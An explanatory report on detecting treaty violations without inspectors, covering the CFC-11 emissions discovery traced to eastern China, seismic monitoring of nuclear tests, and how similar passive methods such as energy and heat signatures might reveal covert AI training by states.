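# How treaty violations are discovered without inspectors, and what could reveal covert AI development

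## What detection without inspectors requires

Treaty verification is how one party to an agreement determines whether another is keeping it. Governments developed much of the practice for nuclear weapons, where they usually combine declarations of what each side holds, on-site inspections and remote surveillance. Sometimes only surveillance is available, because a state refuses visits, never declared the site, or does not know that one of its own companies is committing the violation. Finding the breach then depends on passive detection, the use of traces that outsiders can observe without the suspected party's permission or an inspector on site. Several treaty violations have been discovered this way. The same approach may matter for the development of artificial intelligence, which no treaty yet limits but which governments have begun to discuss.

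### How governments normally check a treaty

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, had the usual arrangement, in which each side told the other what it possessed and sent notice of changes. In the treaty's first eleven months, they exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Over the same months, US teams carried out 16 inspections in Russia, and Russian teams 17 in the United States.

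Inspections differ in what triggers them. *Verification and implementation*, a teaching text on arms control, describes baseline inspections, which record a starting inventory, and routine inspections, which follow a schedule. A challenge inspection happens when another party invokes the treaty's rules to demand a visit to a suspect site.

States monitor each other remotely through national technical means, which are their own satellites, radars and other equipment for collecting information from outside the other country's territory. The Congressional Research Service points out that the United States and Russia would run these systems with or without a treaty, because they want the intelligence anyway. Inspections, by contrast, exist only because a treaty provides for them, so they end when the treaty lapses or a party withdraws.

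Arms control has had to work without inspectors before. Soviet objections to inspections held up agreements for much of the Cold War. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, aerial photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering. New START expired in February 2026, after Russia had suspended its participation. As the expiry approached, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposed a replacement that would rely on satellites and some help from the country being observed. For example, each country would open missile silo doors as a satellite passed overhead, or lay out the re-entry vehicles that carry warheads so that the other could count them from space. Some of these objects might be decoys, so the count would give only an upper limit.

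Even opening a silo door is a form of cooperation. Without any cooperation, an observer has only what can be detected from outside: gas, heat, vibration, light, trucks, electricity use, purchases, and employees who talk. Nobody can question the staff or look inside a closed building. The lack of declarations also makes detection harder, though this is easier to overlook. A satellite image can contradict a false inventory, but without an inventory, the observer has to work out independently what should be there.

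Atmospheric chemists, shipping analysts and journalists can come across a violation, as states can, so passive detection includes more than national technical means in the strict sense. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the older term more broadly, to include much of what passive detection does. It lists remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers as national technical means, because a government can use all of these with little or no access to the suspected country.

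### From a signature to a response

Discovering a violation from outside takes several steps, which a gas leak in an apartment building can illustrate. The activity leaves a signature, or measurable trace, such as the smell of gas in the stairwell. The observer needs a baseline, which is what the measurement would be if everyone complied. For the stairwell, the baseline is no smell. A departure from the baseline, such as a smell in the stairwell today, is an anomaly. Attribution ties the anomaly to a place and a responsible party, so somebody sniffs from door to door and asks who rents the apartment. The observer also has to rule out other causes, since a blocked drain can smell much the same. The last step is a response, which for the leak means closing the valve and calling the gas company.

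The order can vary. An analyst who finds a strange building in a satellite photograph already knows its location, and then has to establish a baseline by finding out what buildings of that sort normally look like.

The Congressional Research Service describes a process that begins with the treaty's text, which defines what counts as a breach. Monitoring systems then collect data, and analysts sort it and compare sources. The next step is evaluation, which the Service calls more political than technical. The treaty may be vague about the activity in question, and some uncertainty nearly always survives the analysis, so political leaders have to judge whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and whether it matters. If so, they can raise it privately, take it to a forum that the treaty provides, adjust their own forces or, in the extreme, leave the treaty. Passive detection makes evaluation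 harder, because the accused can deny everything and no inspector is there to settle the matter.

The smallest breach an observer can detect depends largely on how much the baseline varies. Suppose a region's electricity use varies by 50 megawatts from week to week for unknown reasons. A hidden load of 500 megawatts would stand out, but one of 10 megawatts would not. The observer could set the alarm to respond to smaller changes, but ordinary variation would then cause false alarms, and governments will soon ignore a monitoring system that produces many of them.

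The United States has treated an agreement as "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. A detection method that misses small violations can meet this standard if those violations do little harm. This is a fairly safe assumption for nuclear missiles, since a few extra missiles change little between countries that have hundreds. How much a small hidden AI project could achieve is an open question, so it is unclear whether a method that misses such projects would be good enough.

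### Totals, events, sites and goods

Some breaches show up only as a change in a measured total. For example, the atmosphere held more CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas, than it should have under a global production ban. A related method, the material balance, compares what producers made with what anyone can locate, and the gap sets an upper limit on how much could be hidden. Totals are valuable because they include places where nobody thought to look. However, a total for the whole atmosphere, or for all the chips a factory ever shipped, doesn't show where a breach happened or who was responsible.

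Only instruments that are already running can record the tremor from a brief event such as an underground explosion. If several instruments record it, the differences in arrival time soon give the location of its source. Any argument is then usually about the cause, since earthquakes and mining blasts also shake the ground.

Sites and goods stay around to be examined. An analyst can check old satellite images to see when construction started, or wait for a clear day to get a new one. An investigator can buy a suspicious product and test it. The first photograph of a building shows where it is, but its purpose may remain in doubt for years. A large windowless hall with heavy cooling equipment might hold computers that train AI models or mine cryptocurrency.

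It also matters who collected the data, and why. Governments built some sensors to check a treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes the network that monitors nuclear testing, whose roughly 300 stations pick up the acoustic waves and airborne particles that a test produces so that analysts can infer where it took place. Much other evidence comes from data collected for other purposes. Climate scientists sample the air, and satellite companies photograph farmland for paying customers. Wasil and colleagues mention economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use, using electricity statistics that were not designed for that check, and suspected that the growth figures were too high.

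A purpose-built network has known accuracy and steady coverage, and the parties have agreed in advance to give its readings some weight. But it is expensive and is designed to detect only what the negotiators foresaw. Data borrowed from science or business cost little and may expose a violator who never thought about them. However, they have gaps where the scientists or companies had no reason to look, collection can stop when a grant or contract ends, and the accused party never agreed to accept them as evidence.

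### What a large AI project consists of

Engineers develop a large AI model through a training run, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well on a huge body of text, images or other data. They measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation. Training the most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP, according to Wasil and colleagues, and later runs have used more.

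Ordinary computers would need an absurdly long time for that, so developers use AI chips, processors built for training and running large models. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, has become a common unit of account. Analysts convert a mixed collection of chips into H100-equivalents, so that a chip with twice the H100's computing speed counts as two. An H100-equivalent measures capacity, which is how fast a project can compute. FLOP measures the work done by the end. The two are related by a simple product:

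total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. If a developer achieves 40 percent of that, a plausible round figure, 10,000 H100s finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, and 1,000 finish it in nearly ten months. A covert AI project, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties to an agreement that forbids it or requires its declaration, could therefore use fewer chips to be harder to notice on any given day, but it would have to stay hidden for longer.

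The physical traces of AI development come from the chips it uses. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling. Practically all of this power turns into heat, which has to leave the building. The chips must also exchange intermediate results constantly during training, so developers have a strong reason to keep them close together on fast connections. They usually house the chips in a data center, a building full of servers with its own electrical supply and cooling plant. But 1,000 chips draw at most 0.7 megawatts, which can pass for the load of an ordinary commercial building.

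Wasil and colleagues think a decent measurement of a site's energy supply should allow a rough estimate of the FLOP it performs, though perhaps one accurate enough to catch only large violations. They also note that a violator could try to evade detection by putting the data center underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, placing it inside a power plant or dividing the work among several smaller sites.

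### What an agreement could forbid

The two most common kinds of rule cover data centers and training. Data center rules could cap computing capacity or networking, or require declaration of any facility above a certain size. For training, Wasil and colleagues give the examples of a limit on the FLOP in a single run, a license for each large run, and restrictions on the data or algorithms that developers may use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft text, combines both kinds of rule and would prohibit large-scale training and monitor AI chips.

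Passive detection works much better for rules about how much computing capacity exists and where it is than for rules about how people use it. An undeclared data center is a fixed object that uses power and gives off heat, and someone had to make and deliver its chips. A forbidden training run inside a declared data center may add almost no outward signs, because a legal run would use the same building and chips. Wasil and colleagues note that even inspectors visiting a data center could probably detect an unauthorized run only if the chips kept logs of their activity.

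In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about verification as a whole. They conclude that states could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. But one scheme they describe involves a great deal of access, with special verification hardware inside the data centers and a shared facility that both sides have checked. They also argue that whether states can reach an agreement may depend on whether they can verify it. If so, better passive detection could help even before a treaty exists, by making it less risky to sign one.

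### Where talks between governments stood in December 2026

No such agreement was close. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages from the American and Chinese statements that match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing writes "AI." The quoted passages contain no limit that anyone could verify.

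Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The most specific result came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said afterward that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Compliance would be hard to verify from a distance in any case, because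 a drone looks the same whether a person or a machine gave the order.

On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the proposed guardrails, which include prompt reporting of incidents by developers and checks by independent experts. These would be a modest version of declarations and inspections, though none of the guardrails caps training or computing capacity. The next G20 summit was due in Miami in mid-December, with another meeting between Trump and Xi. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Washington planned to press members at the summit not to create new AI oversight bodies.

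No treaty prohibits training an AI model of any size in any country, and the closest binding rules are national ones on chips. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced AI chip that China could buy under US license in November 2026. Smuggling a more advanced chip into China breaks US law. That same month, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

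## How air measurements exposed banned CFC-11 production

In May 2018, scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that somebody was probably manufacturing CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that every country had agreed to stop making. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, inferred this from a slight change in clean air at remote places such as Hawaii, Greenland and the South Pole, without visiting a factory or intercepting a shipment. A year later, another team used stations closer to industry to trace roughly half of the extra gas to eastern China.

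### The gas and the ban

CFC-11, or trichlorofluoromethane, is a synthetic compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers used it mostly to make insulating foam, and also in cooling equipment and spray cans. The gas drifts up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks it apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to stop producing CFCs by January 1, 1996, and developing countries by January 1, 2010. The treaty controls production and consumption but not emissions, as its scientific panel notes in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). The owner of an old refrigerator, for example, may keep it and let it leak. Extra CFC-11 in the air is therefore not a breach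 in itself, and whoever finds it still has to show that a factory made it after the ban.

Governments report their own production to the treaty's secretariat. According to those reports, world production of CFC-11 had been below 500 tonnes a year since 2010, compared with about 350,000 at the peak in the 1980s.

CFC-11 is well suited to passive detection. It has no significant natural source, and air trapped in polar snow before industrial production began contains essentially none. It also survives in the atmosphere for about 52 years on average, long enough for winds to spread it around the globe, so a dozen stations far from any factory can track the world total.

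### Two networks that were already measuring

Two programs had been tracking CFC-11 since the late 1970s. NOAA's began in 1977 by analyzing weekly air samples from five sites. The other started in 1978 and grew into the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), an international network whose instruments analyze the air on site many times a day.

By the 2010s, NOAA was filling pairs of flasks with air about once a week at 12 remote sites and sending them to its laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. It took the samples when the wind blew from a clean direction. It also ran automatic instruments at several sites. AGAGE had nine stations with identical equipment and a few affiliated stations.

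Both networks were meant to sample background air, which no nearby city or factory has recently polluted. In Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Scientists Discover Source of New CFC emissions*, AGAGE's Ron Prinn says the founders chose remote locations to follow global changes. Besides atmospheric science, checking the treaty was part of the purpose, at least at NOAA. Butler (2019), in *2019 Governor’s Awards for High-Impact Research Project Nomination Form*, describes years of work to make the measurements precise enough to reveal noncompliance. Butler directed the NOAA division behind the discovery and was nominating the team for a prize, so the account is flattering, but it is also the fullest description of the order in which the work was done.

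Having two networks helped because they used different instruments and calibrated them separately. Their CFC-11 readings differ by up to about 1 part per trillion (ppt), or half a percent, which is about as much as the yearly change that exposed the violation. From 2008 to 2012, some of NOAA's instruments showed CFC-11 falling 0.2 ppt a year faster than AGAGE's did. The difference became negligible only when NOAA revised its calibration in 2016.

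### A decline that slowed down

With production over, the only large source of emissions should have been the "bank," atmospheric chemists' term for the CFC-11 still in old foam, refrigerators and cooling plants. The bank should have released less each year as it emptied, so the rate at which concentrations fell should have risen toward a limit of about 2 percent a year.

From 2002 to 2012, the concentration instead fell at a constant 2.1 ppt a year, or 0.85 percent. The decline then slowed, averaging only 1.0 ppt a year, or 0.4 percent, between mid-2015 and mid-2017. The expected figure for those years was about 2.5 ppt, according to the fact sheet that accompanied the paper, NOAA's *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). The concentration still fell throughout, and Dwayne Heard, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Leeds, said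 that lecturers used the graph of it to show students that the ban was working (Chemistry World's *Surprise increase in trichlorofluoromethane emissions linked to east Asia*).

A simple budget shows why a slower decline implies higher emissions:

yearly change in burden = emissions − (burden ÷ lifetime)

The burden is the total amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, and the lifetime is how long an average molecule survives there. Dividing the burden by the lifetime gives the amount destroyed each year. Scientists can measure the burden and its yearly change, and they have estimates of the lifetime, so they can estimate each year's emissions by adding the change in the burden to the amount destroyed.

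Montzka and colleagues used a CFC-11 lifetime of 57.5 years in their main calculation. The concentration averaged roughly 246 ppt from 2002 to 2012, so about 4.3 ppt should have disappeared each year (246 ÷ 57.5). It actually fell by 2.1 ppt a year, so emissions were replacing about 2.2 ppt. By 2016, the concentration was near 230 ppt and the yearly loss about 4.0 ppt, but the concentration fell by only 1.0 ppt, so emissions must have replaced the other 3.0 ppt. One ppt of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,000 tonnes, so by this rough calculation, emissions rose from 53,000 tonnes a year to 72,000.

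A little of the slowdown would have happened even with steady emissions. As the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere falls, less of it is destroyed each year. That would have slowed the decline from 2.1 ppt a year to about 1.8, but not to the observed 1.0.

The published estimate of the increase is lower than this because Montzka and colleagues averaged over different years (2014 to 2016) and used a model with three boxes instead of one. The boxes are the lower air of the northern hemisphere, the lower air of the southern hemisphere, and the stratosphere, and the model moves gas between them at realistic speeds. It gave emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year (one standard deviation), or 25 ± 13 percent.

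Errors in the lifetime of CFC-11 hardly affect the estimated increase in emissions, although the accepted range is wide, from 43 to 67 years. In the rough calculation above, assuming a lifetime of 52 years raises emissions to 63,000 tonnes in the earlier period and 82,000 in the later one, but the difference is still 19,000. Montzka and colleagues found that the whole range of lifetimes added only about 1,500 tonnes to the uncertainty in the increase. Uncertainty about the lifetime therefore makes it harder to estimate total emissions than to tell whether they have changed.

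The air measurements would probably have missed an extra two or three thousand tonnes of emissions a year. Between 2002 and 2012, yearly emissions estimates ranged from about 51,000 to 57,000 tonnes. The estimate for 2013, the first year of the increase, was 58,700 tonnes with an uncertainty of 5,300, so nobody could have distinguished it from an ordinary year. The 2014 estimate of 68,900 tonnes was well outside the earlier range.

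### Could the atmosphere have changed instead?

The most mundane explanation was a faulty instrument, and according to Butler, the team checked for that first. NOAA measured CFC-11 with three systems, and all of them showed the slowdown in its decline. AGAGE's data later confirmed it.

That still left the possibility that the atmosphere had started destroying CFC-11 more slowly. The gas breaks down only after air carries it into the stratosphere, and the strength of this circulation varies from year to year. If less CFC-11 was going up, or less depleted air was coming back down, concentrations near the ground would have declined more slowly even if emissions hadn't increased.

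One check was to compare CFC-11 concentrations in the two hemispheres. Most CFC-11 comes from the Northern Hemisphere, and air takes about a year to cross the equator, so concentrations are slightly higher in the north, and the difference grows when emissions rise. The difference increased from 1.8 ppt in 2012 to 2.9 ppt in 2014–2017. Slower mixing between the hemispheres could also have caused this, but Montzka and colleagues calculated that the mixing time would have had to lengthen from 1.1 to 1.7 years. Measurements of two other industrial gases that cross the equator in the same way showed that the mixing time had changed by less than 10 percent.

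The team also ran three-dimensional simulations of the atmosphere, using the actual winds of each year. When they held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the measured one, and the difference between the hemispheres did not grow as it had in the measurements. Adding the full 13,000-tonne increase made the simulated concentration fall too slowly. Unusual circulation seemed to account for part of the slowdown in CFC-11's decline, and the team warned that the true increase in emissions might be as little as half their estimate.

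Later work removed most of that doubt. Using a longer record from both networks and correcting for the winds, Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that emissions were 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. They judged it unlikely that circulation had inflated the original figure by as much as half. The extra years helped because the effects of unusual winds tend to average out over three to five years.

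The evidence that Butler calls the "smoking gun" came from Mauna Loa, a high-altitude observatory in Hawaii. In autumn, winds sometimes carry polluted air there from Asia. Before 2013, samples with more of certain industrial gases, such as the refrigerant HCFC-22, had no more CFC-11 than other samples. After 2012, CFC-11 rose and fell with those gases. The extra variation in CFC-11 was only about half a percent, but a change in the stratosphere could not explain why it coincided with industrial pollution. The team then used weather records to trace the air in particular samples back 30 days, and found that the samples with more CFC-11 had come from eastern Asia.

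Measurements at Mauna Loa could not provide a reliable estimate of CFC-11 emissions. Researchers tried scaling from China's estimated HCFC-22 emissions and got 30,000 to 40,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, more than twice what later measurements found for eastern China. They said their data could not establish the source with confidence.

### Could old foam have leaked faster?

By this point, the team had good evidence of higher emissions, but emissions are legal. If the gas came from foam made before the ban, nobody had broken the treaty.

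Montzka and colleagues tested this with a material balance, a method analysts also use to look for missing AI chips. They started from an estimate that the bank held 1,420,000 tonnes in 2008, then added each year's reported production and subtracted each year's emissions. On the paper's figures, the bank would have shrunk to about 960,000 tonnes by the start of 2016. Emissions that year were about 68,000 tonnes, or 7 percent of what was left. The same calculation for 2002 gives a bank of more than 1.6 million tonnes and a leak rate of a little over 3 percent. So if governments had reported their production truthfully, the world's old foam must have been leaking about twice as fast in 2016 as in 2002.

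The team could find no reason for the leak rate to double. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11, but demolition picks up gradually, and it should have raised emissions first in developed countries, which used most of the gas in the 1970s. US emissions instead fell between 2008 and 2014. The team also considered accidental production in factories making related chemicals, but expected the amounts to be small and mostly captured. They called a doubled leak rate improbable and concluded that the likely cause was unreported new production. Butler's nomination says the team found the alternative "not possible," which is stronger than anything in the paper.

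The weak point is uncertainty about the size of the bank. Estimates for 2018 ranged from 900,000 to 2,300,000 tonnes, and at the largest estimate, the leak rate would look unremarkable. But it would still have had to jump by about a quarter worldwide within two or three years, for no known reason, so the suddenness of the increase is better evidence than the calculated leak rate.

Later evidence came from carbon tetrachloride, which factories use to make CFC-11 and which does not leak from old foam. Chipperfield and colleagues report that eastern China's emissions of the chemical rose from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to 10,000 in 2014–2017, then fell again. This pattern is what one would expect if factories had restarted production, but it would not prove much alone, because carbon tetrachloride has other sources and its global emissions did not clearly follow the same pattern.

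The bank also made it hard to estimate what emissions would be under full compliance. Emissions stayed roughly level from 2002 to 2012, when they should have been falling, and Montzka and colleagues acknowledge a gap in understanding dating back to the early 2000s. Nobody could call the lack of decline a violation, because an error in the bank estimates might explain it. Researchers had a strong case only after emissions rose.

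The estimated size of the breach also depends on the baseline. The excess through 2019 is about 70,000 tonnes when measured against the 2008–2012 average, and between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes when measured against the decline that should have followed the ban.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

"Somewhere in eastern Asia" covers several countries. To narrow it down, researchers needed stations close enough to industry to catch pollution before it dispersed.

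Two such stations were already running, at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and on Hateruma, a small Japanese island near Taiwan. They measure the background level when clean ocean air arrives, and their readings spike when the wind comes from an industrial region. At Gosan, these spikes stayed about the same size from 2008 to 2012. From 2013 to 2017 they were larger, with some reaching 50 to 70 ppt above the background, far more than the half-percent variation at Mauna Loa.

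A spike shows that there is a source upwind. To work out where it is and how much it emits, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used inverse modeling, which reasons backward from the readings at a station to the emissions that would produce them. The calculation starts from this relationship:

station reading = background + sum over all regions of (emissions × sensitivity) + error

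The sensitivity is how much a given amount of emissions from one region would raise the reading at that hour. A computer model calculates it from weather data, and it changes as the wind shifts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Monday's air has passed only over region A, and the model shows a rise of 2 ppt at the station for every 1,000 tonnes A emits per year. If the station measures 10 ppt above background, A must be emitting about 5,000 tonnes a year. Tuesday's air has crossed both A and B, and the model now shows a rise of 1 ppt for every 1,000 tonnes a year from A and 3 ppt for every 1,000 tonnes a year from B. The station measures 11 ppt above background. A's 5,000 tonnes account for 5 ppt, which leaves 6 ppt for B, so B is emitting about 2,000 tonnes a year.

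Real cases involve many more regions and thousands of readings, and no set of emissions fits every reading exactly. The modelers look for the set that fits best overall, then work out how far it could change before the fit became poor. Groups at the University of Bristol, the UK's Met Office, the Swiss laboratory Empa and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology all ran models, which helped partly because errors in the simulated winds can put emissions in the wrong place.

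The researchers found that eastern mainland China had emitted about 6,400 tonnes of CFC-11 a year in 2008–2012 and about 13,400 a year in 2014–2017. Annual emissions rose by 7,000 tonnes, plus or minus 3,000, between the two periods, mainly in and around the northeastern provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They found no significant increase in Japan, on the Korean peninsula or in any other region that their stations could monitor.

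Rigby and colleagues again checked whether old foam could explain the emissions, this time for this region, and again concluded that new production was the likely cause. Journalists and an environmental group had already found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11, which supported that conclusion. The air measurements could not show which company, or even which industry, was responsible, and two provinces are a large area to search.

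They also could not measure production directly. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that only 25 to 45 percent of the CFC-11 used in foam escapes while the foam is being made and installed, so the amount produced was probably two to four times the extra emissions. The rest stays trapped in the foam and will leak out of buildings and appliances over the coming decades.

### Why the rest could not be placed

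The two networks estimated the global increase at 11,000 and 17,000 tonnes a year. Eastern China's 7,000 tonnes is about 64 percent of the smaller figure and 41 percent of the larger. Rigby and colleagues reported this share as "at least 40 to 60 per cent." The remaining 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year was unexplained.

The main reason was that most of the world had no suitable stations. Park, who led the Gosan station, said its measurements and Hateruma's covered only northeastern China, western Japan and the Korean peninsula. Other AGAGE stations could detect emissions from parts of North America, Europe and southern Australia. The researchers wrote in the University of Bristol's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* that India, Russia, South America and most of Africa had no comparable coverage. They added that the puzzle would have remained unsolved if the main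 sources had been a few hundred kilometers farther west or south in China.

The remote stations usually couldn't trace CFC-11 to an unmonitored region, because by the time the gas reached them it had mixed with so much other air that it only added to the world total.

An AGAGE-affiliated station at Shangdianzi, in northern China, missed the whole increase because its CFC-11 record ends in mid-2011, when there was contamination near the instrument. China's own network had been collecting weekly samples at seven sites since 2010, but weekly samples can easily miss a plume that passes in a day. Rigby and colleagues relied on the frequent measurements from Korea and Japan.

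Some of the unexplained increase may not be real, because the estimates of Chinese and global emissions are both uncertain by thousands of tonnes. Allowing for the errors in both, Chipperfield and colleagues attributed 60 ± 40 percent of the increase to eastern China, so the region's share could be anywhere from a fifth to all of it. According to NOAA's summary, the 2022 ozone assessment said only that researchers had found the source region for at least half of the unexpected emissions.

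### How long it took

Emissions began to rise in 2013. Counting from the start of that year, the main dates were as follows.

| Event | Date | Time since start of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists notice the anomaly | 2016 | 3 to 4 years |
| NOAA's team submits its paper | November 7, 2017 | 4 years 10 months |
| The paper appears online | May 16, 2018 | 5 years 4 months |
| The finding on eastern China appears | May 22, 2019 | 6 years 4 months |

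The date in the first row comes from the University of Bristol's *Tracking and tackling unreported CFC emissions*, and the last date comes from Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019).

Part of the delay was unavoidable with this method. To calculate a year's emissions, the team needed measurements up to the middle of the following year. A larger violation would have stood out sooner, but the 2013 increase was too small. The team could not have had a clear figure for 2014 until mid-2015, about two and a half years after the increase began.

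After noticing the anomaly, scientists took roughly another two years to publish it. Before suggesting that a country had broken the treaty, they had to rule out the instruments, the winds and old foam as causes. Journal review and publication took the last six months. Part of the delay also strengthened the evidence, because each additional year of high emissions made a temporary quirk of the weather a less likely explanation.

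Finding the region took another year. The Gosan station had been recording larger spikes since 2013, so much of the evidence already existed when the first paper came out. Researchers at the University of Bristol say that scientists began searching other stations' records immediately after the paper's publication. If someone had routinely run the regional calculation, they might have noticed the increase in eastern China earlier, perhaps even before the global one.

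The damage during those years was limited because the ozone layer responds to CFC-11 accumulated over decades, and emissions had fallen back by 2019. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the extra emissions through 2019 will delay the global recovery of ozone to its 1980 level by 0.4 to 1.3 years. Each further million tonnes of CFC-11 emissions would add about three years to the delay.

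## Telling a secret nuclear test from an earthquake

The atmospheric chemists could wait for another year of data when they doubted their CFC-11 results. But an underground nuclear explosion lasts less than a second, and afterward little except leaking gas can add to what the instruments recorded. Analysts also have to distinguish a test from the many thousands of earthquakes and mining blasts that happen every year.

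Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, which helped keep underground testing legal for decades. On-site inspections could help settle doubtful cases, but inspectors could also double as spies. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year as part of a complete test ban, but Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

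### Which ban binds which country

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. China and France never joined it. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Accusations of cheating kept the 1974 treaty from taking effect until 1990, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026).

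The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the treaty's negotiators took this to mean any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Experiments that stop short of such a reaction remain legal, and the United States conducts them in tunnels in Nevada.

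By 2026, 187 countries had signed the CTBT and 178 had ratified it, but it takes effect only when all 44 countries listed in an annex have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing: the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. International law obliges signatories not to undermine a treaty's purpose, even before it takes effect. A secret Chinese test would therefore break a commitment, as Rombach notes, whereas North Korea's tests did not breach the CTBT.

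The treaty's monitoring network is nearly finished and running, but nobody can use the treaty's inspections until the treaty enters into force.

### What the stations measure

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, operates the network. In February 2026, the CTBTO (2026) counted 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. The plan includes 170 seismic stations, 60 stations for infrasound, 11 for underwater sound and 80 for radioactive material, plus 16 laboratories.

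Seismic stations, which record ground movement, are the main way to detect an underground test. Many are arrays, groups of sensors spread over several kilometers. A passing wave reaches the sensors at slightly different moments, which reveals the direction it came from. Analysts can also line up the recordings and add them together, which strengthens the wave and partly cancels the random noise. According to Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, 16 sensors can in theory pick up a signal four times weaker than one sensor can, though the real gain is smaller.

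Infrasound stations detect explosions in the atmosphere by measuring sound waves that are too low for people to hear and can travel thousands of kilometers. Hydroacoustic stations detect explosions in the sea. Sound carries so well in deep water that 11 stations can cover the oceans.

Radionuclide stations draw air through filters that catch radioactive dust, and half of the planned 80 also collect xenon, a gas that does not react with rock and can seep out through cracks. Radioactive material is the only one of the four kinds of evidence that can show an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough pile of conventional explosives shakes the ground in much the same way as a nuclear bomb.

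The CTBTO says the network can currently detect explosions anywhere in the world down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. It can detect smaller ones in places with many nearby stations and good records of past events.

### Earthquake or explosion?

Analysts usually start with a tremor's location, which they work out from the times its seismic waves reach different stations. A tremor under the open ocean or an active copper mine is less suspicious than one under an old test site.

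Depth can distinguish an earthquake from a nuclear test, because nobody has set off a nuclear device more than about three kilometers down and many earthquakes start below ten. But depth is hard to measure for small events. On June 22, 2020, an earthquake of about magnitude 4 struck western China. The CTBTO's bulletin put it at the surface, according to Kitov. The US Geological Survey put an event at the same minute ten kilometers down, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. Both depths are typical defaults that seismologists enter when the data do not determine the depth.

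The most useful test for small events compares two kinds of seismic wave. P waves squeeze and stretch the rock in the direction they travel, and S waves, which are slower, shake it from side to side. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, which produces mostly P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong S waves. Analysts divide the strength of the P wave by that of the S wave and compare the result with the ratios for known explosions and earthquakes. The comparison works best with events from the same area recorded at the same station, because the rock along the way weakens the two waves by different amounts.

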